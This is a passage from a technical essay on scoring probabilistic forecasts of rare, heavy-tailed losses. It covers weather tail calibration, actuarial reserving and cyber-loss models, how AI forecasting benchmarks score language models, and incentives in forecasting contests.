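Allen and colleagues tested these checks on forecasts of the next day's rain and snow at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, with 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations. They statistically corrected the European weather centre's forecasts, once with a logistic distribution and once with a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail.

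The logistic version had an average CRPS about 1% better, so the score alone would have favoured it. But its tail was too light, and it decisively failed both tail tests at 10 mm and 15 mm. The extreme value version did much better. At 15 mm, its positions were consistent with an even spread (a p-value of 0.83), but the test of how often such rain occurred gave a p-value of 0.04. These tests treat all the pairs as independent. About 400 observations, roughly one in 200, exceeded 15 mm.

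In practice every check needs a finite threshold, so Wessel and colleagues define tail calibration at a chosen threshold instead of in the limit. When training their British wind models, they also tried a penalty that depended only on the positions and ignored how often extreme winds occurred. The positions became more even, but every other measure of performance got much worse.

Record heat is a more extreme test. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, counted a temperature in 2022 as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. In forecasts made three days ahead, the European weather centre's physics-based system had an occurrence ratio of 1.48, so records happened about 50% more often than forecast. A statistical correction improved its Brier score for records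 by 14%, but the ratio fell to 0.72, so the system now forecast too many records. The AI model WeatherNext2 had a ratio of 0.97, even though its developers had trained it on the ordinary CRPS. Records are rare in any one place, but the study combined a year of forecasts for land areas across the world.

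## How do actuaries use these scores?

Actuaries estimate what insurers will have to pay. An insurer that held only the mean of its future payments would run short too often (half the time, if the total followed a normal distribution). Regulators therefore set requirements that depend on the whole distribution.

In Australia the regulator is the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA). APRA's *GPS 340 Insurance Liability Valuation* (2023) requires insurers to start from a central estimate, which is the mean, and add a margin for uncertainty. The result must be at least the larger of two amounts:

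- the amount that has a 75% probability of being enough
- the mean plus half a standard deviation

For a normal distribution, the 75% quantile is larger than the mean plus half a standard deviation, because it lies 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. For a skewed distribution, the mean plus half a standard deviation can be larger. An exponential distribution with a mean of $10 million, for example, has a 75% quantile of $13.9 million, while its mean plus half a standard deviation is $15 million.

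Neither the 75% quantile nor the mean plus half a standard deviation suits a single rare, large loss. The firm in the running example has a 98% chance of no loss, so its 75% quantile is zero. Its mean plus half a standard deviation is $1.5 million under the lighter forecast but infinite under the true one. APRA applies the minimum to an insurer's liabilities as a whole, and ordinary claims usually make up much of their cost. Pooling many firms raises the 75% quantile above zero, but the variance under the true forecast stays infinite.

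Other insurance regulations use a quantile further into the tail. *Stochastic loss reserving with mixture density neural networks* (2021) contrasts Australia's 75% quantile with the 99.5% quantile in Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers. The firm's 99.5% quantile is $16 million under the lighter forecast, $25 million under the true one and $30 million under the heavier one.

### Pricing and reserving

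Actuaries forecast losses mainly for pricing and reserving. In pricing, they estimate how often insured events will happen and how large the losses will be. In reserving, they estimate how much the insurer still has to pay for events that have already happened, including some that nobody has reported yet.

The log score suits pricing because it splits into a part for frequency and a part for size. If g is the density of the loss given that one occurs, then in a year with a loss of x the firm's log score is

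−ln 0.02 − ln g(x).

An actuary can fit and grade the frequency of large losses and their sizes separately. Suppose 1,000 similar firms have 20 losses above $10 million in a year. The frequency with the best total log score is 20/1,000, or 2%, and the best tail index is the average of ln(x/10) over the 20 losses, where x is the size of each loss in millions of dollars.

A flexible enough model can get an excellent score on the data used to fit it, so actuaries grade models on data they held back. *Modelling the occurrence and reporting dynamics of weather-related home insurance claims* (2026) uses the log-likelihood of later claims to grade models jointly on how many claims arise and how long customers take to report them. It also measures the squared and absolute errors in the daily number of claims, and notes that days with many claims largely determine the squared error. Log-likelihoods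 can't compare a regional model with a national one because the two forecast different quantities, so the study adds up the regional forecasts and compares the errors in the national totals.

*Joint estimation of insurance loss development factors using Bayesian hidden Markov models* (2024) also evaluates reserving models by log score and squared error on later data, and warns that the two measures may rank models differently. It reports a standard error for each difference in score between models, so readers can judge whether the difference might be due to chance. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger point out that actuaries rarely choose between a clearly right model and a clearly wrong one. A full ranking gives them a second choice if the top model is too hard to explain or breaks a regulator's rules.

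### Claims cut off by deductibles and limits

Insurers often don't observe the whole loss. Policyholders bear losses up to the deductible and may not report losses below it. Statisticians call this missing data truncation. When a loss exceeds the policy limit, the insurer pays only the limit and may never learn the full amount, which is called censoring.

Suppose the firm's policy covers the part of any loss between $20 million and $50 million. The insurer sees only losses above $20 million, so the actuary divides by the forecast probability of exceeding that amount. The log score for a claim is then

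−ln(f(x)/P(L > 20)) for an exact loss x below $50 million,

−ln(P(L > 50)/P(L > 20)) for a claim that reaches the limit.

Suppose the insurer pays the full $30 million. The actuary then knows only that the loss was at least $50 million. Under the firm's tail formula, the chance that a loss above $20 million also exceeds $50 million is (20/50)^(1/γ).

| | Lighter (γ = 1/3) | True (γ = 2/3) | Heavier (γ = 0.8) |
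|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a claim reaches the limit | 6.4% | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Log score if it does | 2.75 | 1.37 | 1.15 |

Actuaries can use the same score to fit the tail index, γ. For each claim, let t be ln(x/20), where x is the claim amount, or 50 if the claim reached the limit. Leaving out terms that are the same for every γ, an exact claim adds ln γ + t/γ to the total score and a claim at the limit adds t/γ. The total is lowest when γ equals the sum of all the t values divided by the number of exact claims.

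Mistakes about the cut-offs can be expensive. If the actuary treats claims at the limit as losses of exactly $50 million, the estimate of γ settles near 0.50 instead of 0.67, however many claims there are. An insurer that used this estimate to price an extension of the cover from $50 million to $100 million would charge only a little over half its expected cost. If the actuary handles the limit correctly but treats the claims as a complete record of losses above $10 million, the estimate settles near 1.6, which implies an infinite mean loss.

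Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study before the event of interest. Rindt and colleagues proved in 2022 that the log score for such data is strictly proper, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) also examines this score. The proof assumes that the time a patient leaves is independent of the time of the event, given what is known about the patient. Several popular alternatives, including the usual adaptations of the Brier score, are not proper.

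For insurance, this means a firm's policy limit should carry no information about its losses beyond what the model already uses. The assumption fails if firms that expect very large losses buy higher limits. It also tends to fail for claims that are still open, because large claims often take longer to settle. Even when the assumption holds, these claims can test only the total probability the forecast gives to losses above $50 million, not how it spreads that probability over larger amounts.

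### Combining eighteen reserving models

Reserving actuaries usually arrange past payments in a triangle. Each row is a period in which accidents happened, and each column is the number of periods since then. The oldest row is complete, while the newest has a single entry. Actuaries forecast the missing lower half of the square.

Avanzi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Ensemble distributional forecasting for insurance loss reserving*, used the log score to combine eighteen models for this task. Some of the models follow inflation, some the number of claims reported or closed, and others allow for periods with no payments or for changing volatility. Actuaries often average several models by judgement, but Avanzi and colleagues let the data choose the weights:

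1. Hold back the payments from the latest calendar periods, and fit each model to the earlier ones by maximum likelihood.
2. Record the density that each fitted model gives to each payment held back.
3. Choose weights, none of them negative and adding up to 1, that give the weighted average of the densities the best mean log score.
4. Refit all the models to the whole triangle, and combine their forecasts of the lower half with these weights.

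The third step starts with equal weights and repeats a simple update. It multiplies each model's weight by the average, over the payments held back, of

(the model's density)/(the combined density).

A model that usually gave the actual payments a higher density than the combination did gains weight.

One set of weights may not suit every accident period. A model based on closed claims works well for old periods, where few claims remain open, but poorly for recent ones. Avanzi and colleagues therefore chose one set of weights for the older periods and another for the newer ones. Recent periods have no late-stage payments yet, so they also used payments held back from the older periods to choose the second set.

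They tested the method on 100 simulated datasets, each a triangle of 40 periods, with features of real claims such as slow settlement and volatile payments. The log score was best when the older group ended at period 15. The table shows the number of datasets in which this combination was significantly better than the single model that had done best on the held-back payments, and the number in which it was significantly better than an equal weighting of all eighteen models. The adjusted test allows for correlation between errors.

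| | Against the best single model | Against equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, standard test | 99 | 94 |
| Log score, adjusted test | 84 | 92 |
| CRPS, standard test | 92 | 50 |
| CRPS, adjusted test | 83 | 13 |

The average CRPS was 16.56 for the combination and 17.18 for the best single model. Equal weights did much better under the CRPS than under the log score. Avanzi and colleagues suggest that a few very poor models in the average do little harm to the CRPS, which penalizes large errors of small probability only lightly.

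Those poor models did matter for the 75th percentile of total reserves, which Australian insurers need. Equal weighting missed it by 19% on average. The combinations that ended the older group between periods 15 and 20 were more accurate than the best single model, but some others were not. This part of the evidence is weaker because the "true" percentile came from only 100 simulated totals. About 25 of those totals lie above the 75th percentile, but on average only 0.5 would lie above the 99.5th.

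With triangles of 20 periods, the average log scores were 5.38 for the best single model, 5.23 for equal weights and 5.22 for the combination. The combination was significantly better than the best single model in 65 of the 100 datasets and better than equal weights in 47. The benefit of choosing the weights carefully was therefore less certain with less data.

Avanzi and colleagues also merged the structures of the two most heavily weighted models into one. The merged model had a better log score than the simpler of the two on the data used for fitting (3.86 compared with 3.94) but a slightly worse score on later data (3.98 compared with 3.97). A weighted average of the two original models scored 3.95 on the later data.

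### When the log score and the mean error disagree

In one case from the neural-network study, the model with the smaller average error had the worse log score. The researchers trained a network to correct a standard reserving model's mistakes. In one set of 50 simulated triangles, insurers gradually settled claims faster, which the standard model can't represent. The network sometimes overcorrected and forecast negative payments, so the researchers also tried a version that kept its late forecasts within a plausible range.

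| | Standard model | Corrected | Corrected, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error per payment | 591,505 | 378,898 | 436,415 |
| Log score per payment | 14.97 | 15.23 | 14.95 |
| Root mean squared error of total reserves | 260 million | 101 million | 180 million |
| Pinball loss of total reserves at 95% | 13.5 million | 13.7 million | 9.1 million |

The unrestricted correction reduced the error per payment by 36% but worsened the average log score. It had the better log score in 58% of the triangles, so large losses in the rest must have outweighed its gains. The researchers attribute this mainly to late payments, which vary greatly relative to their mean and which the standard model's distribution fit better than the network's mixture of normal distributions did. Limiting the late forecasts increased the squared error but improved the log score.

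An insurer choosing by squared error would pick the unrestricted version. But at the 95% quantile of total reserves, that version did no better than the standard model, and the limited version did much better than both.

The researchers also found two weaknesses in the log score. When the network's central forecast was poor, the network could improve its log score by exaggerating the volatility instead of correcting the mean, so they added a squared-error term when training some models. They could not use the log score for total reserves because the simulated totals usually fell completely outside the forecast distributions.

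The measures don't always conflict. On real Australian injury claims from 2005 to 2014, a network trained without the standard model as a starting point beat the standard model on both. Its average squared-error measure was 16% lower, and its log score was 13.07 compared with 14.04.

The ranking of forecasting methods can depend on whether actuaries compare mean or median scores. *mCube* (2022) compares three methods of reserving for individual injury claims at the insurer Allianz. The study's own method had the lowest mean CRPS, but another had the lowest median CRPS because it suited claims with smaller reserves. The mean gives more weight to expensive claims, which matter more to an insurer's total.

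### Cyber losses

Cyber insurance has shorter records and heavier tails. In the data behind *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 85% of events cost less than $2 million, but the mean loss was about 160 times the median and exceeded the 90% quantile. A forecaster graded by absolute error would do best to report the median, which would greatly understate the mean loss.

Actuaries have trouble agreeing even on the tail index. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) compares several methods of estimating it in each industry. The estimates varied widely, and one method failed in every industry because the samples were too small. Most of the more reliable methods indicated tails so heavy that premiums based on them would be exorbitant. The study therefore also examines how assumptions about the recording of losses affect the estimates.

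The choice of distribution is also uncertain. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) fitted three distributions to the size of cyber losses and compared their quantiles with the data. The lognormal and log-logistic both fitted adequately, as simpler alternatives to a model built on the generalized Pareto distribution. But the log-logistic has a power-law tail, and the lognormal's tail eventually falls faster than any power law. Two forecasts can therefore fit the recorded losses about equally well but assign very different probabilities to losses far larger than any recorded.

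Actuaries can supplement scarce data on catastrophes with data on smaller events. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) starts with only 24 cyber catastrophes in 30 years, each costing at least $1 billion. It adds smaller events from insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024, and uses the number of victims as a stand-in for economic loss. The two sets of events were consistent with each other, and a power law was plausible. Each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times less likely.

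From this they estimated that an event 100 times as large as the largest catastrophe of 2020–2024 would happen about once in 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. If the largest event in five years is roughly a one-in-five-year event, the chance falls by a factor of about 41 when size grows 100-fold, or about 6.4 for each tenfold increase, which matches their range.

Henderson and colleagues describe such a loss as catastrophic but not extraordinary compared with those in other kinds of insurance. However, a five- to sevenfold fall in probability for each tenfold increase in loss corresponds to a tail index between about 1.2 and 1.4, so the mean loss would be infinite if the power law continued without an upper limit. Their estimate also assumes that small and large events follow the same formula, which is the condition under which the plain log score is preferable to the weighted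 ones. The smaller events support that assumption within the range of the data, but five years of claims can't test a forecast of an event expected once in 206 years.

### What the practice depends on

Scoring works well for ordinary insurance because insurers pool many similar policies and so have far more losses to score than any one firm. Pooling helps less when one cause can affect many policyholders at once, as in a cyber catastrophe, because a thousand related claims may provide little more evidence than one event. Some questions about the tail also remain open even with a large pool, as the US injury claims showed.

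The future also has to resemble the recent past. Avanzi and colleagues chose their weights using the latest payments because those are the best guide to the next ones. The neural-network study simulated a sudden change, in which claims inflation beyond ordinary price rises jumped from zero to 8% a year. The usual way of dividing the data left too few recent payments for training, so the network failed to capture the jump until the researchers changed the division. They noticed the problem because the errors in the high-inflation periods all went in the same direction, a pattern they might have missed with only a few losses.

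Insurers can also check forecasts against well-defined outcomes. A payment has a date and an amount, and it passes through audited accounts. Some injury claims take many years to settle, but the insurer can compare each year's payments with the forecast.

Where data are scarce, insurers rely on judgement and capital. Because volatile experience produces volatile estimates, APRA allows actuaries to use judgement to keep those estimates within what the data justify. Actuaries must document material changes in the risk margin, and the insurer's board is ultimately responsible for the valuation. Under APRA's *GPS 115 Capital Adequacy*, insurers also hold capital against the risk that their liabilities turn out larger than reported, so they have some protection even when their forecasts of the tail are wrong.

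## What do the scores used in AI evaluation miss?

Insurers grade forecasts of the whole distribution of losses because they have to hold money in reserve for bad years. Most tests of AI forecasting grade simpler forecasts. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually give a probability for a yes-or-no question, and time-series models usually give one number for each future date. A growing minority of tests require a distribution.

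### The main benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a leading test of how well language models forecast. As the research organisation Epoch AI describes it, some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases of economic figures, share prices and armed conflicts. All of them have yes-or-no answers. The main measure is now the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

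Brier Index = (1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100%.

Perfect foresight scores 100% on the index, and always answering 50% scores 50%. When the index was introduced, superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems scored 67.9%.

The index barely separates good forecasts of rare risks from bad ones. For the insurer whose firms have either a 0.5% or a 3.5% chance of a large loss, always reporting zero scores 85.9% in the long run, always reporting 2% scores 86.0%, and reporting each firm's true chance scores 86.1%. The difference between the first and last of these scores is less than a tenth of the gap between the superforecasters and the best AI systems.

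Kučinskas and his coauthors first wrote that the index was strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute later accepted a reader's correction that it is not. On a single question, the index is 100% minus the absolute error, so someone who believes the risk is 2% gets the best expected score by reporting zero. Taking the square root of the average Brier score over many questions largely removes this incentive and keeps the same ranking as the average Brier score.

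ForecastBench also adjusts scores for difficulty, because forecasters answer different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while AI systems are still answering new ones. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, reports that ForecastBench defines the difficulty of a market question as the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Few rare losses have a market price to use this way.

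The forecasting platform Metaculus grades AI systems by peer scores, which compare one forecaster's log score with another's. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters had better peer scores than the best AI systems in four quarterly contests up to mid-2025.

For time series, a common measure is the mean absolute scaled error. It divides the average absolute error by that of a simple rule, such as repeating the last value, so the best forecast to report is still the median. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it for TimesX, a benchmark of 190 real series with accompanying text. Similarly, Landsgesell and colleagues point out that TabArena and TALENT, two prominent benchmarks for models that predict from tables of data, mainly use squared-error measures, although many of the models they test produce full distributions.

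Developers adapt their systems to the score a benchmark uses. The system in *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) generates many possible futures for a time series. It submits 25 of them to a benchmark that grades distributions, but only one to a benchmark that grades point forecasts, choosing a highly rated future close to the centre of the whole set.

### Limits on extreme failures

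Some benchmarks that do grade distributions limit how much one very bad forecast can count. *Context is Key* (2024) has 71 tasks that pair a series of numbers with a text about what may affect it. Its score builds on the CRPS and adds a penalty for breaking constraints in the text. If a forecast misses by at least five times the range of the actual values, the benchmark sets the score for that case to 5.

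Even with this cap, a few failures changed the results. GPT-4o had the best average rank across tasks, at 4.4 compared with 4.5 for Llama 3.1 405B. But its average score was much worse, at 0.27 compared with 0.16, because it failed badly on a few tasks, including one whose text used scientific notation.

A cap makes the average score more stable, but it treats a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten the same as one that is wrong by a factor of a million. It can also make a proper score improper. If an examiner caps the firm's CRPS at $5 million a year, all three forecasters receive the same $5 million score whenever the loss exceeds $10 million, so their scores can differ only in years with smaller losses.

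| Expected CRPS per year | Report the true forecast | Report that losses are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Without a cap | $594,000 | $600,000 |
| Capped at $5 million | $106,000 | $100,000 |

With the cap, forecasters score better by denying the risk. Bolin and Wallin's robust CRPS avoids this particular problem because it limits the distances inside its formula and remains proper.

The way a benchmark averages scores can also hide a rare, large error. In one comparison over 120 series, Liu and colleagues use a geometric mean, which multiplies the errors and takes the 120th root. If all the errors were equal and one became a thousand times larger, the geometric mean would rise by 6%, while an ordinary mean would rise more than ninefold.

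### When more capable models score worse

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that the choice of score can reverse the apparent effect of capability on accuracy. They tested 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ordered them by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from standard AI tests. Each model gave its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for each future value. They computed the CRPS from these five numbers, and then the rank correlation between capability and accuracy. A correlation of +1 would mean that a more capable model always scored better, and −1 that it always scored worse.

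The first test, described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), used simulated worlds from Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. Computer players play each game, and the language model reads a report on the world at turn 60. It then forecasts quantities such as a civilisation's treasury, territory or number of cities at seven later dates, ending at turn 270. Nine models that Lee and colleagues examined closely made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so misreading the reports doesn't explain their forecasting errors.

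At turn 90, more capable models tended to have better CRPS values, with a correlation of +0.67 between capability and performance. By turn 270, that correlation had fallen to −0.42. On paired yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, however, the correlation was +0.45 under the Brier score.

The paired questions differed, so Merrill and colleagues also derived yes-or-no forecasts from the five percentiles. They used the median outcome across the worlds as the cutoff, calculated each forecast's probability of exceeding it, and applied the Brier score. For the four quantities that often decline during a game, the same forecasts gave a correlation of +0.50 under this Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS, so the change in sign came from the scoring rule alone.

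The nine models had an average Brier score of 0.264 at turn 270, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. So the positive correlation doesn't mean that the capable models forecast well.

### Fast growth that stops

Merrill and colleagues suspected that the reversal came from fast growth that later stops. To test this, they generated 50 synthetic epidemics from a standard model of infection. Daily cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down. The language models received 60 days of growth as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The control series grew linearly and then dropped. The table gives the correlations under the CRPS, including those for several real datasets.

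| Data | Correlation of capability with accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Game worlds, turn 270 | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Synthetic epidemics | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Linear control | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| Covid-19 cases, 60 countries | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices, 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
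| US measles, 1,339 state-seasons, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |

One appendix reports no correlation for the linear control instead of a positive one, but neither result shows more capable models doing worse. The correlation was +0.70 in a second control, where the drop was permanent, and a weak +0.14 for influenza, which rises less steeply than measles.

The measles data are the strongest real-world evidence because Merrill and colleagues included every season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate records. They chose the Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation series knowing that the trend had broken. For measles, the models were given the first 12 weeks of each season. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and turned negative only at longer horizons.

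The game result is less certain. Its interval barely excludes zero, and without the treasury questions the correlation for quantities that often decline was only −0.26 at turn 270. But when Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families, the full result strengthened to −0.68, so near-duplicate models are unlikely to have produced the pattern.

### Scale and post-training

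More capable models are usually newer and differ in many other ways, so a correlation across companies can't show what causes the pattern. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared four versions of Llama 3.1, two with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and two with 405 billion. At each size, one version had only learned to predict text, while the other had also gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Each version continued 100 synthetic epidemics and 100 linear series ten times each, and they calculated the CRPS directly from those continuations.

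| CRPS 210 days ahead | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Linear series, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, no post-training | 190 | 3,100 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, no post-training | 680 | 67,000 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |

The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series at both ends. Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the forecasts were worst with both. Post-training made the CRPS at least ten times worse in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, but it never did so for forecasts 16 days ahead.

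The simulated populations never exceeded one million people, so a CRPS of 10¹⁶ means the model continued an exponential curve far beyond what was possible. The model was given only numbers, with no instructions, which is not how most people would ask for a forecast. The experiment does show that model size and post-training can both strengthen this tendency to continue exponential growth, but it can't separate the effects of the several methods in Meta's post-training.

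Benchmark designers want caps because a few series can otherwise determine the average score. In these results, the untrimmed mean for the largest post-trained model was 3.9 × 10⁵⁴.

### Too high or too low?

The capable models did poorly mostly at the 90th percentile. In the game, the correlation between capability and the pinball loss at that level went from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270, while the correlation at the 10th percentile barely changed. More capable models raised their upper percentiles in response to the growth, so when growth stopped, those percentiles were far above the outcome. Merrill and colleagues conclude that this makes the models score worse on the many routine cases but better when an outcome is high.

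A forecast's 90th percentile should exceed the outcome 90% of the time. On average across the models, it did so for only 61% of outcomes at turn 270 and 21% of measles outcomes at 16 weeks, so most measles forecasts were too low even at the 90th percentile. More capable models came closer to the correct frequency (a correlation of +0.54).

The pinball loss at this level weights shortfalls by 0.9 and excesses by 0.1. If the percentile is too low 79% of the time, raising it slightly in every forecast improves the average score by

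0.79 × 0.9 − 0.21 × 0.1 = 0.69

for each extra case. Moderately higher percentiles would have helped. The capable models' worse averages probably came from enormous overshoots in a minority of forecasts. Three models, including o4-mini, had an average CRPS above 100,000 measles cases, while three older Mistral models averaged about 400.

The Brier scores support the same conclusion. Merrill and colleagues computed them for measles at nine cutoffs, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and capability correlated positively with accuracy at every one. Since the CRPS covers every cutoff, the more capable models must have lost most of their advantage at cutoffs above nearly all actual outcomes. They gave too much probability to case numbers that almost never occurred. A Brier score with a high enough cutoff should also show this, and Merrill and colleagues recommend such cutoffs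 as an alternative to the CRPS.

Scoring in raw units adds to the effect. The measles scores are in cases, so states with large outbreaks count for more than states with small ones, and one runaway forecast can outweigh hundreds of good ones. But units explain only part of the effect. Merrill and colleagues still found −0.59 after dividing the hyperinflation scores by the scale of each series, and the game result for quantities that often decline kept its sign when they rescaled the scores. Scoring the logarithm of the outcome would further reduce the influence of runaway forecasts and might change the ranking.

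The choice of series also matters. Every synthetic epidemic turned down before the last forecast date, so a forecaster who expected growth to continue was always eventually wrong. Merrill and colleagues did not test series in which fast growth continued, where higher upper percentiles might well have scored better.

Most of the tests were also run without telling the models what the numbers measured. Naming the country and start date raised the Covid-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles, one sentence saying that the series described a communicable disease raised it from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks. Naming the data did not help with hyperinflation, although four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise them, then gave a median forecast about seven million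 times too high.

### If underestimation is the main fear

The less capable models in this study set their 90th percentiles too low more often, so the study doesn't show that they are safer for someone who fears underestimation. If a hospital needs the probability that demand will exceed its number of beds, the relevant test is the Brier score at that cutoff. On measles, the more capable models did better at every cutoff tried. An insurer whose cover has a limit is in a similar position, because it pays the same amount however far losses exceed the limit.

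Upper percentiles that are far too high could lead to absurd premiums or reserves for anyone who uses the forecast's mean, sets aside money in proportion to a high quantile, or sells cover without a limit. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which gives more weight to large outcomes, would still penalise these errors. It would help to report how often outcomes exceed each stated percentile, as well as the average score, because the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

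None of this tests forecasts of very rare losses. The five percentiles don't show how the top 10% of probability is spread. The firm has a 98% chance of no loss, so all five percentiles are zero under the lighter, true and heavier forecasts. A CRPS computed from those percentiles would be the same for all three forecasters, however large the loss.

### Other tests of distributions

Greater capability doesn't generally make distributional forecasts worse. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked language models to estimate 178 statistics, such as the average funding of a certain type of company, and to give each estimate as a distribution. They divided each model's average CRPS by that of a simple estimate from five random data points, so a ratio below 1 means the model did better.

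| CRPS ratio | Salaries | Health | Company finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.56 | 19.17 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.56 | 2.76 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.17 | 1.01 |

Larger and newer models did better here, but even o4-mini didn't beat an estimate from five data points in any of the three areas. It would have looked better on a simple count of wins, since on the health questions the mean of its distribution was closer to the truth than the five-point estimate 74% of the time. As with GPT-4o in *Context is Key*, large errors in a minority of cases can offset many small successes.

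The models always chose a normal, beta or lognormal distribution. None of these has a power-law tail, so none could represent the firm's losses far into the tail. But the questions were about population averages, for which these distributions may be reasonable, so the test gives little evidence about how the models would describe individual large losses.

AI models often rank differently under different scores. Among the nine models in Lee and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-5.1 had the best average Brier score (0.220), but o3 had the best CRPS. In an earlier study of yes-or-no and other categorical forecasts, Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers found a correlation of only 0.15 between the rankings under the Brier and log scores.

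*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compares models for tabular data on 101 datasets under many scores. Models that did well on squared error could rank lower on measures of the whole distribution. The leading models differed little, though. The top two had average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73 under the CRPS, and most of the leading group differed negligibly from the first on a standard measure of effect size.

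The ranking of methods can also change from one dataset to another, even under the same scoring measure. Liu and colleagues compared three methods by mean absolute scaled error on TimesX and *Context is Key*. On *Context is Key*, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more accurate than TimesFM, which uses only the numerical data. On TimesX, TimesFM was slightly more accurate. They attribute the difference to the unusually specific texts in *Context is Key*, some of which describe exactly how its designers had altered the series.

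ScoringBench includes a version of the CRPS that emphasises high quantiles, but only mildly. This version weights each quantile level by its square, which gives levels above 99% about 3% of the total weight, compared with 1% in the ordinary CRPS. Each test set has at most 600 observations, so only about six would lie beyond the true 99% quantile. A model could therefore rank first on this measure with a poor forecast of one-in-a-thousand outcomes.

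## When do forecasters have reason not to report what they believe?

A proper score rewards honesty only if the forecaster cares solely about the expected score. Forecasters also want prizes, reputations and steady pay, and some platforms grade them by improper rules. These incentives can lead forecasters to report rare risks as more or less likely than they believe.

### Prizes for the best score

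Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions about independent events, each with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. One reports 0.1% every time and the other always reports zero. The probability that none of the events happens is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, and in that case the forecaster who reported zero scores better on every question. The table shows how far ahead or behind a forecaster who understates the risk would finish.

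| Score and report | No event (90.5%) | One event (9.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, reporting zero | Ahead by 0.0001 | Behind by 0.0019 |
| Log, reporting zero | Ahead by 0.10 | Behind by infinity |
| Log, reporting 1 in 10,000 | Ahead by 0.09 | Behind by 2.21 |

The penalties differ enormously, but the chance of winning is the same. If only first place counts, losing by an infinite margin is no worse than losing by 0.0019. The honest forecaster becomes the more likely winner only after 693 questions.

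*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proves that no contest can always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Its simplest example also applies to rare events. If Ann believes the risk is 2% and knows that Bob will report 1%, an honest report wins only if the event happens. If she reports 0.5% instead, she wins if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 98% likely.

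In a contest with many entrants, the incentive to report zero can reverse. If 100 contestants all report zero on the 100 questions and organisers break ties at random, each has a 1% chance of the prize. A contestant who switches to 0.1% has a 9.5% chance, because they win whenever at least one event happens. If contestants could choose only between these two reports, they would all have about the same chance of winning when roughly 90 of them reported zero.

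*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that honesty need not become the best strategy however long a contest runs, though organisers often assume that it does. Suppose an expert knows which outcome of each question has a 90% chance, while the rivals know nothing and report 50%. Under the Brier score, an expert who reports 90% beats them if more than 70% of the likelier outcomes occur, while an expert who reports 70% beats them if more than 60% occur. The expert therefore gains by moving towards the rivals, whatever the contest's length. An expert who knows that a risk is 0.1% could likewise gain by moving towards rivals who say 2%.

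Monroe and colleagues show that two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a chance of winning and both are unsure enough about the outcomes and each other's reports. When events are rare, there is little doubt about most outcomes, so the result gives less reason to expect honesty.

Contestants act on such incentives. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 basketball-forecasting contest, who modelled his rivals' likely entries and searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) notes that forecasters just behind the leader near the end of a contest have reason to gamble on extreme reports. It recommends collecting all forecasts in advance, which stops forecasters from reacting to the standings but doesn't remove the incentives above.

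### Limits on extreme reports

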